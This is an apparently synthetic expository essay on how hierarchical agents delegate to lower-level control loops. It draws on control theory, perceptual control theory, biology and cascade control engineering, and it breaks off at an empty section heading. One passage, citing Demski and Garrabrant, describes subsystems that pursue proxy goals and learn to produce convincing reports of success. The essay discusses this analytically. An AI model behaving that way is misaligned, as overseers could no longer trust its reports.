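# Delegation to Lower-Level Control Loops in Hierarchical Agents

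## Control loops, hierarchies and what it means to delegate

A hierarchical agent is a person, animal, machine or organisation in which some controllers set the targets that other controllers pursue. The lowest-level controllers handle recurring problems, such as keeping balance, holding the flow in a pipe steady or answering routine requests. Higher-level controllers work on broader, slower problems, such as where to walk or how much to produce. Delegation links these levels and raises the question of how much the higher ones depend on the lower ones. A company director can think about next year because other people are handling today's orders, but that doesn't mean that nobody could plan ahead without such help, or that losing one order clerk would stop the director from doing so.

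A person walking to a lecture hall can plan the order of the arguments in her speech while her legs adjust to kerbs, slopes and gusts of wind. When she arrives, she can say a lot about the speech but almost nothing about where she put her feet.

### One loop, and a second loop above it

A control loop measures something with a sensor, compares the reading with a target, and acts to reduce the difference, which is called the error. In a heated room, the sensor is a thermometer, the target might be 20 °C, and the action is to add heat. The target is also called the reference value or set point. A disturbance is anything outside the loop that pushes the temperature away from the reference value, such as an open window or a cold night.

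*A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control* (Carey, Mansell and Tai, 2014) shows that two equations are enough to describe a control loop. Inside the controller, the error is the reference value minus the perceived value (*e = r − p*). Outside it, the controlled variable is the controller's output plus the disturbance (*cv = o + d*). An amplification constant turns error into output, and the sensor turns the controlled variable back into a perceived value, which closes the loop. A real loop also needs some slowing, or it may overshoot and swing back and forth.

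Most household thermostats switch the heating on and off, but the arithmetic is easier for a heater whose output grows with the error. Suppose the target is 20 °C, the unheated room would sit at 5 °C, and the heater adds 19 degrees of warmth for every degree of error. The room then settles at 19.25 °C, where an error of 0.75 degrees produces 14.25 degrees of heating. If a cold night lowers the unheated temperature to −5 °C, the heating rises to 23.75 degrees and the room settles at 18.75 °C. The ten-degree disturbance has cooled the room by half a degree, whereas a heater stuck at its old output would have let it fall to 9.25 °C. In general, the loop divides a disturbance by one plus the amplification constant, which in this case gives 1 + 19 = 20.

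The loop kept the temperature nearly constant by varying the heating, without predicting the cold night. Carey and colleagues regard a predictable state maintained by unpredictable actions as the mark of control. But if the heater can add no more than 20 degrees, the cold night leaves the room at 15 °C, and each further degree of cooling outside lowers the room temperature by a degree. The controller is then saturated, meaning that it is already acting at its limit and cannot correct any further.

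Someone who reads the energy meter once a week and wants to keep the month's heating bill within a budget is also running a control loop. The sensed quantity is spending, the reference value is the budget, and the action is turning the thermostat down from 20 °C to 19 °C. That action changes the thermostat's reference value, so she is the higher-level controller and the thermostat is the lower-level one. In general, the higher-level of two controllers sets the reference value, task or limits of the other. Engineers often use this arrangement. *Hierarchical Systems*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes nested control as an outer loop that adjusts the reference signal or parameters of an inner one. The psychologist William Powers based his theory of behaviour, perceptual control theory, on the same relation. *The Take Control Course*, which applies the theory to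 group therapy, gives the example of a person whose goal of being successful sets a goal of meeting deadlines, which sets a goal of staying late tonight.

A controller is therefore "higher" when it sets another's target, whatever its size or composition. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) calls functions "layers" and physical components "levels". A nerve cell is at a lower physical level than the person it belongs to, but that alone does not make it a lower-level controller. The paper treats slower and more complex layers as higher. These are usually also the layers that set targets for others, because the effect of a new target is hard to judge until the lower loop has settled. The meter reader, for example, learns little from her adjustment until the room has settled at its new temperature. Time-scale separation means that the lower loop settles much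 faster than the higher loop changes its target, and control engineers have a good deal of mathematics on what goes wrong without it.

### Each layer's virtual body

With more than two controllers, the same relation holds between each controller and the one below it. In *Hierarchical Control*, part of their AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth recommend a design in which everything beneath a layer serves as that layer's "virtual body". The layer sends commands to this body and receives percepts from it, as if only muscles and sense organs were underneath. Poole and Mackworth reject the design that many people would try first, in which sensors feed a full description of the world to one reasoning engine, which sends commands to the motors. In that design, slow reasoning about distant goals gets in the way of fast reactions to obstacles.

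Three functions specify a layer. All three take as input the layer's memory, the percepts from below and the commands from above. One function updates the memory, another produces commands for the layer below, and the third produces percepts for the layer above. Percepts get simpler on the way up because each layer passes on only what the next one needs.

Their example is a delivery robot that moves at constant speed, cannot stop, and has a single whisker that detects obstacles in front and slightly to the right. The top layer has a list of named places. It looks up the coordinates of the next place and sends them to the middle layer with a time limit of 200 steps. The middle layer, which has neither the list nor the names, steers towards the coordinates, turns left whenever the whisker touches something, and reports whether the robot has arrived. The lowest layer turns steering commands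 into movement and reports position, direction and the state of the whisker. No layer contains a map, yet in simulation the robot gets round two obstacles that were in none of its instructions and visits all four places on its list.

The "arrived" report also makes escalation possible, which means the lower-level controller can pass up a problem it cannot solve. In the textbook's simple version, the top layer doesn't use the report this way. When the 200 steps run out, it moves on to the next place on the list, whether or not the robot reached the previous one. Reporting a failure is of little use unless the layer above can respond to it.

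Aircraft have a similar division of labour. In the scheme that Matni and colleagues take from the Apollo missions, a guidance layer computes a trajectory and passes it down to a fast control layer, which keeps the craft stable along that trajectory and passes the tracking error back up.

The walker's nervous system has loops of very different speeds. *What is the contribution of voluntary and reflex processes to sensorimotor control* (Cherif, Zenzeri and Loram, 2022) gives response times in the leg muscles of 50–80 milliseconds for loops through the spinal cord, 90–120 milliseconds for loops through the cortex, and up to half a second or more for slower loops through deeper parts of the brain. According to *Automaticity of walking* (Clark, 2015), circuits in the spinal cord, brainstem and cerebellum let healthy adults walk steadily with little attention.

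Walking still takes some attention in people, however, as the title of *Human treadmill walking needs attention* indicates, whereas many animals can step on a treadmill after surgeons have cut the spinal cord. Cherif and colleagues strapped 22 volunteers to a motor-driven frame that tipped like a person standing upright, had them balance it with signals from their own leg muscles, and disturbed it with sudden pushes. Slow, variable processes contributed more to the response than fast reflexes did. The experiment tested standing balance under awkward conditions, so it is limited evidence about easy walking. Still, a walker has probably delegated most of walking rather than all of it, and the amount delegated varies. *Precise cortical contributions to sensorimotor feedback control during reactive balance* reports that the cortex becomes progressively more involved as a balancing task gets harder,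 which looks like escalation in the body.

### Handing over the target and leaving the means open

Delegation means giving a lower-level controller a target and letting it choose the actions to reach that target. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) describes a similar idea, open delegation, in which one agent asks another "to bring it about that" something is the case. The paper puts closed delegation, in which the second agent only executes fully specified actions, at the opposite end. Most real cases fall between the two.

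Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that open delegation is often unavoidable because the task may require local, up-to-date knowledge that the delegator lacks, or a reaction too fast for anyone at a distance. The more discretion a delegate has, the more likely the result is to differ from what the delegator expected. Someone may therefore need to check the result, but delegating a task doesn't settle whether the delegate, a third party, the delegator or nobody will do so. The meter reader, for example, lets the thermostat check the room temperature but checks the bill herself.

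Dividing work among more people resembles delegation, but it is not delegation if the manager still makes every decision. Ten clerks who each open a tenth of the post will finish sooner than one, but if they ask the manager what to do with every letter, the manager has as many decisions to make as before.

Dictating every movement fails in another way. The heater stuck at 14.25 degrees was following an exact instruction that had been right for the previous day's weather, and the room went cold. Whoever dictates actions has to notice each disturbance and issue a new instruction. If the walker had to order every muscle contraction, she would have to interrupt the speech to correct for a gust of wind.

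Bargaining among equals differs from delegation. Two flatmates with separate budgets may haggle over the thermostat and change each other's minds, but neither sets the other's target. A heterarchy is an arrangement of controllers that influence one another without any single controller in charge. Real organisations combine hierarchy and heterarchy, with departments bargaining with each other and delegating internally.

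Researchers who study AI agents often define delegation more narrowly. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat it as also transferring authority and responsibility, normally for tasks more complex than a software subroutine would handle, so a thermostat would hardly qualify. They apply this definition loosely, since they also describe hierarchical reinforcement learning, where one part of a learning system sets goals for another, as delegation within a single agent. The broader definition usefully covers spinal circuits and flow controllers, which cannot accept responsibility, but it leaves out motive. Employees, unlike flow controllers, may have private reasons to do something other than what their employer asked, so a result about flow controllers does not carry over to firms without further argument.

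### Agency as scope

To ask whether agency depends on delegation, we need a way to compare degrees of agency. We can use scope, which is the range of problems and the span of time and space over which an agent can achieve its aims. The thermostat's scope is one variable in one room over a few hours, and the meter reader's is one household's bill over a month.

The idea owes much to the biologist Michael Levin, who proposed in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019) comparing agents of any kind by their "cognitive light cone", the boundary in space and time of the events they can measure and try to affect. A tick's cone is tiny. A dog remembers a good deal but can't care about events two weeks or several miles away, while people plan decades ahead. The boundary can also shrink. In Levin's account of cancer, cells that lose electrical contact with their neighbours stop maintaining an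 organ that should last for decades and pursue only their own growth.

Scope is stricter than the light cone because it counts only what an agent can bring about. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) allows that an agent may pursue a goal it cannot reach. By that standard, someone who works towards humanity's survival after the death of the sun has an enormous light cone, though her scope may be quite ordinary. The difference matters when lower-level controllers fail. If the walker slips and breaks an ankle, she still aims to give the speech but can no longer do so.

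There is a second reason to depart from the account of Levin and Resnik, who hold that agents always consist of parts and that an agent's goals differ in scale from those of its parts. They may be right, but a measure that assumed this would partly settle the question of delegation in advance. An observer can assess scope without knowing how the agent works, by seeing which problems it solves and how far away they lie.

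Scope has several components, and a system can have much of one and little of another. A good receptionist handles a great range of problems in one building on one day, while a space probe does a few things across billions of kilometres. Other definitions of agency focus on a different property. *Feedback is central to agency*, a forum post, treats an agent as a device that moves its surroundings towards a target in a wide variety of environments. A tree does very well by that definition, since it regrows lost limbs and redirects its roots when the water moves. This kind of robustness overlaps with scope, but a robust system can still have little scope, like a thermostat that works in any climate but only holds one temperature in one house. Levin and Resnik doubt that goal-directedness has necessary and sufficient conditions. Scope doesn't need to capture everything that people mean by agency,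 as long as it can be compared before and after delegation.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The most modest claim about delegation, the widening claim, is that an agent has wider scope with a competent lower-level controller than without one. The walker, for example, gets further with her speech than she would if she had to attend to every step. The claim could fail in particular cases, because setting targets and checking results also take effort, and a poor delegate may take up more attention than it frees.

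The necessity claim is the much stronger claim that wide scope is impossible without delegation. If it is true, no mind could plan a speech while walking if it also had to work out every muscle command itself. Examples of delegation helping cannot establish this, however many there are, but a single agent with wide scope and no internal delegation would refute it. Proofs can bear on the claim more directly than examples, and *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent* (2024) offers a theorem according to which adaptability at lower layers limits adaptability at higher ones.

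The failure claim is that when lower-level controllers fail, the scope of the agent above them shrinks. The agent may lose what the controller did, as when a leg gives way, or the higher-level controller may take over the job and have less capacity left for its own. Clark describes this second kind of failure in people whose walking has become less automatic. Deliberate control of the legs is slower and draws on the same limited attention as other tasks, so a person in a crowded shopping mall may miss a puddle on the floor. People who have lost their sense of limb position provide a severe test of the claim.

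Such failures don't prove that delegation is necessary. An agent that developed with a lower-level controller may collapse without it, even though an agent built differently would never have needed it. Continued success doesn't prove that delegation is unnecessary, either. If the walker stumbles but goes on composing her speech, delegation may still be indispensable to her, because another controller may have kept her from falling.

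## The conceptual argument that wide agency rests on delegated tasks

The idea that wide agency rests on delegated tasks is older than control theory. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James urged readers to hand over as much of daily life as possible to "the effortless custody of automatism", which would free the higher powers of the mind for their own work. He took the reasoning from the psychiatrist Henry Maudsley, who had imagined a person for whom no act became easier with repetition. Such a person might spend all day dressing and undressing, and a lifetime on one or two deeds.

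Maudsley's example mixes two effects of practice that James separates. Practice makes movements simpler. A beginner at the piano moves the hand, the forearm and even the head to press a key, while a trained player moves only a finger. This saves effort, but the player could still be choosing every note. Practice also reduces the attention the movements need, and only this effect resembles delegation. James thought that while someone is learning, the mind checks the sensation from each movement before ordering the next. Once the habit has formed, the higher centres send only the command to start, and the sensation from each movement triggers the next.

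Nothing in a chain like that compares a result with a target, so it is not quite a control loop. James's example of a violin pupil comes closer. The teacher puts a book under the pupil's right arm to keep her elbow down. At first she drops the book whenever the notes absorb her attention, but later the faintest change in contact is enough to make her arm press harder. If the bow slips, the unexpected sensation brings her attention back to her grip, which is escalation in the sense used earlier. James also recognized that habits can produce the wrong action, since absent-minded people who went upstairs to dress for dinner had been known to undress and get into bed.

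The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead made a similar point about whole societies in *Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). He wrote that civilization advances as people become able to do more important things without thinking about them. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses and should be made only at decisive moments. His evidence was algebraic notation. A reader can take in *x + y = y + x* at a glance, while the same law in words takes a long sentence and some concentration. Whitehead's example supports the claim that thought is scarce, but it doesn't show that a controller has to replace thought, because a notation has no sensor and corrects no errors.

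### Which step carries the weight

Put together, these remarks suggest an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A controller can attend to only so much.
2. Wide aims presuppose that many narrow variables stay in range.
3. A fixed loop can meet disturbances that recur.
4. So something other than the top controller must meet them.

The second premise is hard to deny. To give a lecture, a person must stay upright, breathe and keep her voice audible. But a variable can stay in range without a controller. Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues, in *Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control* (2012), point out that the elasticity of muscles and tendons and the inertia of the legs produce parts of each stride without any nerve signal commanding them. The "something" in the conclusion may therefore be a passive mechanical property, such as elasticity, rather than a controller.

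The third premise answers an old objection, the regress of little agents. If a mind needs a smaller mind to run its legs, the smaller mind would seem to need an even smaller one, and so on, without anything being explained. The regress stops if each delegate needs less ability than its delegator, and a loop that repeatedly meets the same few disturbances needs very little. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) state the general requirement in *Embedded Agency*: "intelligence must be built up of non-intelligent parts."

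The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose *n* variables each need a correction every *T* seconds, each correction takes *t* seconds, and a fraction *p* of the corrections reaches the top controller. The top controller then spends a share *npt/T* of its time on corrections. With 20 variables, a correction every ten seconds and half a second for each, a controller that does everything itself has no time left for wider aims. If lower loops handle 99 of every 100 corrections, the share falls to 1%, plus the time spent setting targets and checking results. But a controller a thousand times faster could make all the corrections itself in 0.1% of its time. For that controller, the second and third premises are still true, but the conclusion is false.

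The conclusion therefore holds for agents whose top controller is slow compared with the disturbances it faces. People are such agents, at least if their top controller is conscious attention, which is what James and Maudsley had in mind. The problem is worse than their average load suggests, because someone who trips cannot wait until a busy controller is free. But this limit on attention is specific to people, and extending it to all agents requires a general result, such as the theorem Bennett offers in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent*.

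The fast controller also raises the problem of defining a lower-level loop. If its program contains a separate routine for each variable, with its own target, the controller has 20 lower-level loops sharing a processor. If one calculation turns all the readings into all the outputs at once, no part of it has a target of its own. Insisting that this calculation must still contain delegates makes the necessity claim true by definition, so no evidence could count against it.

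### Acting by setting targets

Perceptual control theory explains how a higher controller could use a lower one without doing the lower one's work. Powers (1989) argues for this in *Living Control Systems*, in an article first published in *Science* in 1973, using the example of an imaginary soldier. The soldier stands at attention, and someone pushes his arm sideways with a force that should lift it by 30 degrees, but it moves by only one degree. By the rule for the heated room, that would be a loop with an amplification constant of 29.

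Now the soldier gets an order to point at a passing helicopter. His arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it drifts upwards and sideways as the helicopter approaches. A second loop is keeping the difference between the arm's direction and the line of sight at zero. According to Powers, the arm's own loop doesn't resist this movement because the pointing loop changes the arm loop's reference value rather than exerting force on the arm. The arm loop then does the lifting. The pointing loop needs no information about the arm's weight or the wind's strength, but it must work more slowly than the arm loop.

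An observer can test for both loops by disturbing them separately, pushing on the arm to test one and radioing the pilot to test the other. Powers adds that asking why the soldier does something leads up the hierarchy, and asking how leads down. For example, he raises his arm in order to point, and perhaps he points in order to obey.

This starts a second regress, this time upwards, because every reference value seems to need a higher controller to set it. Powers ends it with inherited reference values for variables that matter to survival. When those variables depart from their reference values, a process he calls reorganisation alters the control systems. This answer is reasonable for hunger and thirst. But Powers declines to rule out any goal at this level, even "self-actualization", and the inherited list explains less if a theorist may keep adding goals to it.

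A later paper, *PCT and Engineering Control Theory* (Powers, 2003), considers the alternative of one central calculation. Powers simulated up to 500 simple controllers in a shared environment. Each controller sensed a different random mixture of all the variables and acted on all of them, with no information about its neighbours' reference values, yet most of the sensed values moved close to their own reference values. A central calculation would have to work out in advance which combination of outputs produces the desired result, and Powers estimated that this would take equipment orders of magnitude more complex. That is a good reason for nerve tissue to use many loops, but it supports delegation only as the simpler design and does not rule out central calculation. The simulation also requires each controller's outputs to mirror its inputs in a particular way, and Powers did not know how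 a nervous system would arrange that.

Each of his layers uses the one below it as a virtual body, as in *Hierarchical Control*. He was just as open about a larger gap in the theory. Of the eleven kinds of perception in his proposed hierarchy, a weighted sum seemed able to produce only the lowest two, and he did not know how the others arise. The theory clearly explains how orders go down the hierarchy, but its account of how information comes up is very incomplete and does not cover planning a lecture.

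Mansell and Carey (2015) are sympathetic to the theory. In *A perceptual control revolution?*, they cite Richard Marken's tests of it in tracking tasks and acknowledge that it has drawn serious objections. They also describe a kind of failure that the four-step argument overlooks. A child wants to stay near safety and also wants to explore, and the two goals set incompatible reference values for the child's distance from a parent. The lower loop may work perfectly and still be unable to match both values. Improving it would not help the child, because the conflict has to be resolved by reorganisation higher up.

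### Levels that arrive from above

Powers describes the hierarchy inside one adult, while the cybernetician Valentin Turchin wanted to know how levels come to exist. He called the process a metasystem transition, and ISSS's glossary entry *Metasystem Transition (Turchin)* quotes a definition in which a number of systems become integrated so that a new level of control emerges. Turchin saw the evolution of animals as a series of these transitions, which web3.lu's *Metasystem Transition* lists: control of position is motion, control of motion is irritability (a simple responsiveness to stimuli), control of irritability is the reflex, control of reflexes is association, control of association is thought, and control of thought is culture.

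Turchin's school also expected the controlled systems to multiply after each transition. Principia Cybernetica (1996), a web project built partly on his ideas, gives the example of bodies growing to contain more and more cells once cells that could cooperate had appeared. This fits the arithmetic above, since a new controller can take on more subsystems only if they make most of their corrections without involving it.

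The series is weak evidence for the necessity claim, though. Turchin drew it up in retrospect, and the meaning of "control" changes from level to level. A pointing loop sets a reference value for an arm, but it is much less clear what culture sets for a thought, or how culture would sense the error. Principia Cybernetica counts the translator that turns a Fortran program into machine instructions as a third level of control over a computer, but such a translator does not monitor the running program and correct it. The series does show that the lower controllers had been working for a long time before anything arose to direct them.

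In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks turned this order of events into a method for building robots, and his robots are the best-known challenge to the picture of a planner with assistants. In his subsumption architecture, the bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting things and works without any other layer. The designer then adds a layer that makes the robot wander, and later one that makes it head for distant places. Each layer has its own route from sensors to motors. A higher layer acts mainly by suppressing or replacing signals in the layers below, which otherwise keep running as before.

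No layer in such a robot assigns tasks to another. The obstacle-avoiding layer already avoided obstacles before any layer was added above it, and interrupting it does not give it a target. Much of this is not delegation by the definition used here. The exploring layer still benefits, because it can head for the far side of the room without dealing with every chair leg. Brooks's robots are therefore evidence that wide behaviour can rest on lower-level control without a delegator. The four-step argument does not need a delegator either, because its conclusion requires only that something else handles the disturbances.

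### Competent cells and the missing top

The argument can also be made from biology, without relying on attention. *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) describes cells, tissues and organs as problem-solvers. It follows James in defining intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. Cells descend from single-celled organisms that had to survive on their own. A body has to restrain the abilities they inherited, but it can also use them. For instance, groups of cells can build an appropriate structure even when they start in the wrong place or in the wrong number.

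This matters to evolution because genes specify proteins, not anatomy directly. Levin argues that working backwards from a desired body shape to the genetic changes that would produce it is impossible in general. Biologists have the genomes of frogs and of axolotls, a kind of salamander, but still cannot predict whether an embryo with cells from both will grow legs. If cells were passive bricks, evolution would have to find the right rule for every brick. Because cells are competent, it can instead search for signals that change their set points, and the cells work out how to reach them. The whole body thereby shapes its parts' goals without dictating their movements, an arrangement Levin calls "task delegation".

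The scarce resource in this version is instruction. Even a central controller of unlimited speed would have to get the correct response to every disturbance from a designer, from evolution or from learning. So the example of the thousandfold faster controller refutes the argument from attention but does not by itself refute Levin's. However, Levin presents his account of evolution as a proposal, and showing that a search is difficult does not show that it is impossible.

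Levin's cells also fit badly into a hierarchy. He describes cells as redirected largely by signals from other cells, which influence one another's behaviour, with no cell in charge of an embryo. The philosophers William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich argued in 2021 that living things in general are organised this way. In their account, an organism is a heterarchy of many control mechanisms, each of which measures something and makes decisions about processes such as feeding, repair or movement.

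The lecturer's breathing illustrates their point. She times her breaths to suit her sentences, so speech directs breathing. But if she runs short of air, breathing interrupts speech, so neither is the higher-level controller in every respect. This is a serious objection to the phrase "the top controller" in the argument, and for organisms it is probably correct. It is a weaker objection to the division of labour, because a process that works over minutes can still depend on faster ones that keep their own variables in range, even if the faster ones can sometimes overrule it.

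Uithol and colleagues raise another objection to the hierarchy. They argue that psychologists draw the same tree diagram for two relations that exclude each other. In one tree, fetching milk consists of walking to the fridge, opening it and grasping the carton. In the other, the goal of fetching milk causes those actions. A whole cannot cause its own parts, so a single tree cannot represent both relations. A convenient description of an action may also be a poor guide to how the brain controls it. Most people would divide a precision grip into movements of the finger and thumb, but recordings suggest that the brain starts from a whole-hand posture and refines it.

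Another problem for the causal tree is that lower processes send feedback upwards and neighbouring movements affect one another. For example, a speaker's lips are already rounding for the "u" of "tulip" while she pronounces the "t". Uithol and colleagues say that influence running in every direction turns the tree into a mesh, so we cannot tell from causation alone which level is higher. They suggest ranking processes by how long they persist. Their example is a simulated network by Yamashita and Tani that controlled a robot. Its 180 units were all connected to one another, but some could change quickly and others only slowly. After training, the fast units encoded reusable movements and the slow units encoded the switches between them, although nobody had programmed a hierarchy.

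A definition based on reference values avoids part of this criticism because it can rank two systems that influence each other. The thermostat's behaviour affects the person who reads the energy meter, but she sets its temperature and it does not set her budget, so she still ranks above it. However, an observer has to be able to find the reference value. No one can point to a signal that serves as an order in Yamashita and Tani's network, and Uithol and colleagues deny that the slow units control the fast ones. The robot clearly divides work between fast and slow processes, but whether any delegation occurs in it may have no definite answer.

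### When the parts have aims of their own

The lower-level controllers discussed so far are too simple to pursue goals that conflict with the agent's. Demski and Garrabrant, who study agents that are part of the world they act on, consider what happens as delegates become more capable. An agent building a house may need a subsystem for the stairs. If the subsystem's only goal is the stairs, it may sacrifice the rest of the house to improve them. If its goal is the whole house, the agent has "a second house-building system inside its head" and has saved no work. A useful subsystem has a smaller goal that still serves the larger one, and Demski and Garrabrant do not know how to guarantee that in general.

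They give three reasons why an agent would end up with such parts. First, splitting a problem into subgoals may be the only efficient way to solve it. Second, a subsystem that cannot represent the whole goal has to work from a proxy, and a system that gets credit for reported success may learn to produce convincing reports. Third, an agent that does not know how to solve a problem has to search for solutions, some of which may pursue goals that nobody chose. They also warn against designs that work only while the parts are about equally powerful.

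Two commenters on the version that Demski and Garrabrant posted as *Subsystem Alignment* (2018) thought the danger was narrower than this. The AI researcher Rohin Shah observed that people routinely pursue subgoals with limited time and familiar methods. He tries to write good posts, for example, but he doesn't recheck every word forever. The other commenter, nostalgebraist, argued that not much can go wrong if a subsystem can only choose which items to show a user, however clever it is. These replies work well for thermostats and many ordinary programs, but less well where the point of delegating is to let the delegate choose its means, because a tighter limit on what a delegate may do also limits which disturbances it can handle. A more capable delegate therefore widens an agent's scope only as far as the delegate's goal stays tied to the agent's own.

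Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks the subject lacks the mathematics for such cases. He is interested in systems where it is useful to see agents at two levels at once, such as a company and its employees. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he counts something as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and goals helps to predict it. He wants a formalism that represents both levels with the same type of mathematical object and lets them hold different beliefs and have goals about each other, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal. He compares the present situation with the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood a good deal about conflict but had no common theory. He considers active inference, a framework from neuroscience that expresses nearly everything as beliefs, a promising candidate. So far he has only listed requirements, and no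 theory yet meets them.

One commenter objected that a human mind is a poor example of an agent made of agents. The commenter wrote that computer scientists like the idea much more than neuroscientists do, and that a mind can be modeled this way but the model isn't very useful. That seems right for most of the loops in this argument. Attributing beliefs to a spinal reflex, for example, doesn't help anyone predict it. But the objection doesn't affect the four-step argument, which requires only lower-level controllers, because a controller can hold a variable steady without being an agent in Dennett's sense.

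A higher-level system made up of agents is not necessarily an agent itself, either. Another reader of Kulveit's post sketched a test under which a decision shows intent only if some combination of beliefs and preferences makes it the single best choice. Under that test, two players can each act with intent while the pair, treated as one decision-maker, does not.

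## Control engineering: how one loop relies on another

Engineers have arranged control loops in hierarchies for decades. These loops have no goals of their own, and an operator can switch them off one at a time, so engineers know fairly precisely what a higher loop gets from a lower one. The usual arrangement is cascade control, in which one controller's output is another controller's reference value. *Cascade Control*, a chapter of the online textbook at control.com, calls this delegation and compares it to a supervisor who gives a subordinate a task and no longer has to handle the details.

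The chapter's example is an industrial dryer. Steam heats air, which passes up through a granular solid and evaporates the water in it. The air must still be hot enough when it leaves at the top to keep water out of the upper layers. In the simplest design, one controller measures the temperature of the outgoing air and adjusts the steam valve. It corrects slowly because the solid takes a long time to warm or cool. If the steam gets cooler, the incoming air cools at once, but the temperature of the outgoing air changes little until much of the solid has cooled too.

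The cascade design adds a thermometer in the inlet duct and a second controller. This inner controller moves the steam valve to hold the inlet air at a reference temperature, and the outer controller, which still reads the outlet, adjusts that reference. The inner loop can correct for changes in the steam, the air flow or the weather before they affect the solid. The chapter describes this as "shielding" the outer loop. The outer loop still has to correct for disturbances that enter further along, such as a wetter batch of solid.

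The inner controller can do this without identifying the disturbance. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cascade and Feedforward Control Schemes* (2006) contrast this approach with feedforward control, which measures one disturbance and moves the valve by a precalculated amount. Feedforward can act even earlier, but it doesn't measure its own results or respond to disturbances that no sensor measures.

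An inner loop can also simplify what the outer loop has to control. The control.com chapter illustrates this with a motor-driven lift. If the position controller sets the motor current directly, any constant output makes the platform keep accelerating. If it sets the target for a speed loop instead, a constant output gives a constant speed, which makes it much easier to stop at the right floor. Similarly, flow loops correct for the uneven response of valves, which tend to respond more strongly when nearly closed than when nearly fully open. The flow then roughly matches the outer controller's output.

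Engineers stack these loops several deep. Control Global's *Cascade Control Perspective Tips* describes a chemical reactor whose temperature controller sets the target temperature for a surrounding jacket. The jacket controller sets a target coolant flow, and the flow controller sets a target valve position, which the valve's positioner maintains with a small cascade of its own. Modern control valves all have positioners, so the article treats every industrial loop as a cascade.

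### The arithmetic of two loops

The MIT notes derive the combined behavior of two nested loops. Let *x* be the intermediate variable, such as the dryer's inlet temperature, and *y* the outlet temperature, both measured as departures from normal. Disturbance *d* acts upstream, on *x*, and disturbance *w* acts downstream, on *y*. The valve movement is *u*, the inner reference value is *r*, and the outer one is *s*. The two parts of the process have gains (amplification constants) *G₂* and *G₁*, and the inner and outer controllers have gains *C₂* and *C₁*.

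For the inner loop, *x = G₂u + d* and *u = C₂(r − x)*. Putting the second equation into the first, and writing *L₂* for *G₂C₂*, gives

*x = (L₂r + d) / (1 + L₂)*.

For the outer loop, *y = G₁x + w* and *r = C₁(s − y)*. Substituting again, and writing *L₁* for *G₁C₁L₂*, gives

*y = (G₁d + (1 + L₂)w + L₁s) / (1 + L₂ + L₁)*.

In the notes, each *G* and *C* is a transfer function, which describes the size of a response and how it develops over time. Once the system has settled, each transfer function reduces to a number.

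Suppose both process gains are 1, the outer reference value is 0, and an upstream disturbance of 1 arrives. A single loop with a gain of 4 leaves an error of 1/5, and the valve offsets 0.8 of the disturbance. A cascade with an inner gain of 9 and an outer gain of 4 leaves an error of 1/46. The valve now offsets 0.98 of the disturbance, but the outer controller changes the reference value it sends to the inner controller by only 0.087. With the inner controller switched off, the valve does not move and the error is 1, whatever reference value the outer controller sends.

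| Arrangement | Error from an upstream disturbance of 1 | Error from a downstream disturbance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One loop, gain 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cascade, inner gain 9, outer gain 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Same cascade, inner reference value fixed at 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Same cascade, inner controller off | 1 | 1 |

The cascade does slightly worse than the single loop against the downstream disturbance, because the inner thermometer doesn't detect that disturbance and an inner loop with a gain of 9 achieves only nine-tenths of the setpoint it receives from the outer controller. At these gains, the cascade helps only against disturbances inside the inner loop.

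This arithmetic does not require two controllers, however. Combining their equations gives *u = −36y − 9x*, and a single controller that read both thermometers and applied this formula would move the valve identically. The improvement comes from the second sensor and how its reading is used, so the example supports the widening claim but not the necessity claim.

Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, argues that engineers can control complex processes with simple linked loops, even when they have only limited information about those processes. He disputes the view that model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the valve movements using a model of the process, can solve all control problems.

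### Why a single loop can't just use more gain

A single loop with a gain of 45 would also leave an error of 1/46, but engineers avoid this because of lag. A controller that reads a slow variable keeps correcting after it has done enough, because the effect hasn't reached the sensor yet. With a high enough gain, each overshoot causes a bigger one in the opposite direction.

*Designing Cascade Control System with PI Controllers*, a worked example from the software company MathWorks, provides a process for testing this. The inner part has one lag of half a second, and the outer part has three lags of one second each. A single proportional loop around the whole process becomes unstable above a gain of 4.32, according to the standard stability calculation. A gain of 4 is therefore close to the limit, and 45 is far above it.

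The inner loop has only one lag, so it can easily use a gain of 9, which also shortens that lag from 0.5 to 0.05 seconds. This reduces the delay in the outer loop and raises its gain limit from 4.32 to 7.0. Control Global says more generally that enclosing a lag in a lower loop effectively removes it from the upper loop, which can then use a higher gain.

MathWorks uses controllers with an integral term, which adds up the error over time and keeps changing the output until the error is gone. Even a slow single loop can eventually bring a steady error to zero this way, so the cascade's advantage is speed. In the simulation, the single loop and the cascade followed changes in the reference value almost equally well, but the cascade was much better at rejecting an upstream disturbance.

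In *Quantitative Analysis of Cascade Control*, Franks and Worley (1956) simulated seven processes on an analog computer and tuned a single loop and a cascade for each as well as they could. They scored the response to each disturbance by adding up the error multiplied by the time since the disturbance began. When the main lag in the outer part of the process was ten times the main lag in the inner part, the cascade scored 2,000 times better on disturbances that entered the inner loop. The improvement is less dramatic than that figure suggests, because slow recovery raises the score so sharply. For example, an error one-twentieth as large that lasts one-tenth as long scores 2,000 times better.

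Their example of a steam-heated reactor, with a lag ratio of about three, is more typical. They predicted a 400-fold improvement for disturbances in the steam supply, 7.4-fold for changes in the mass of product and 3.6-fold for changes in the reference value. So the cascade also helped with disturbances outside the inner loop, which one would not expect from the steady-state arithmetic. This is probably largely because a fast inner loop permits a higher gain in the outer loop. The cascade had no advantage when the outer part of the process had no lag of its own.

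### How much faster the inner loop has to be

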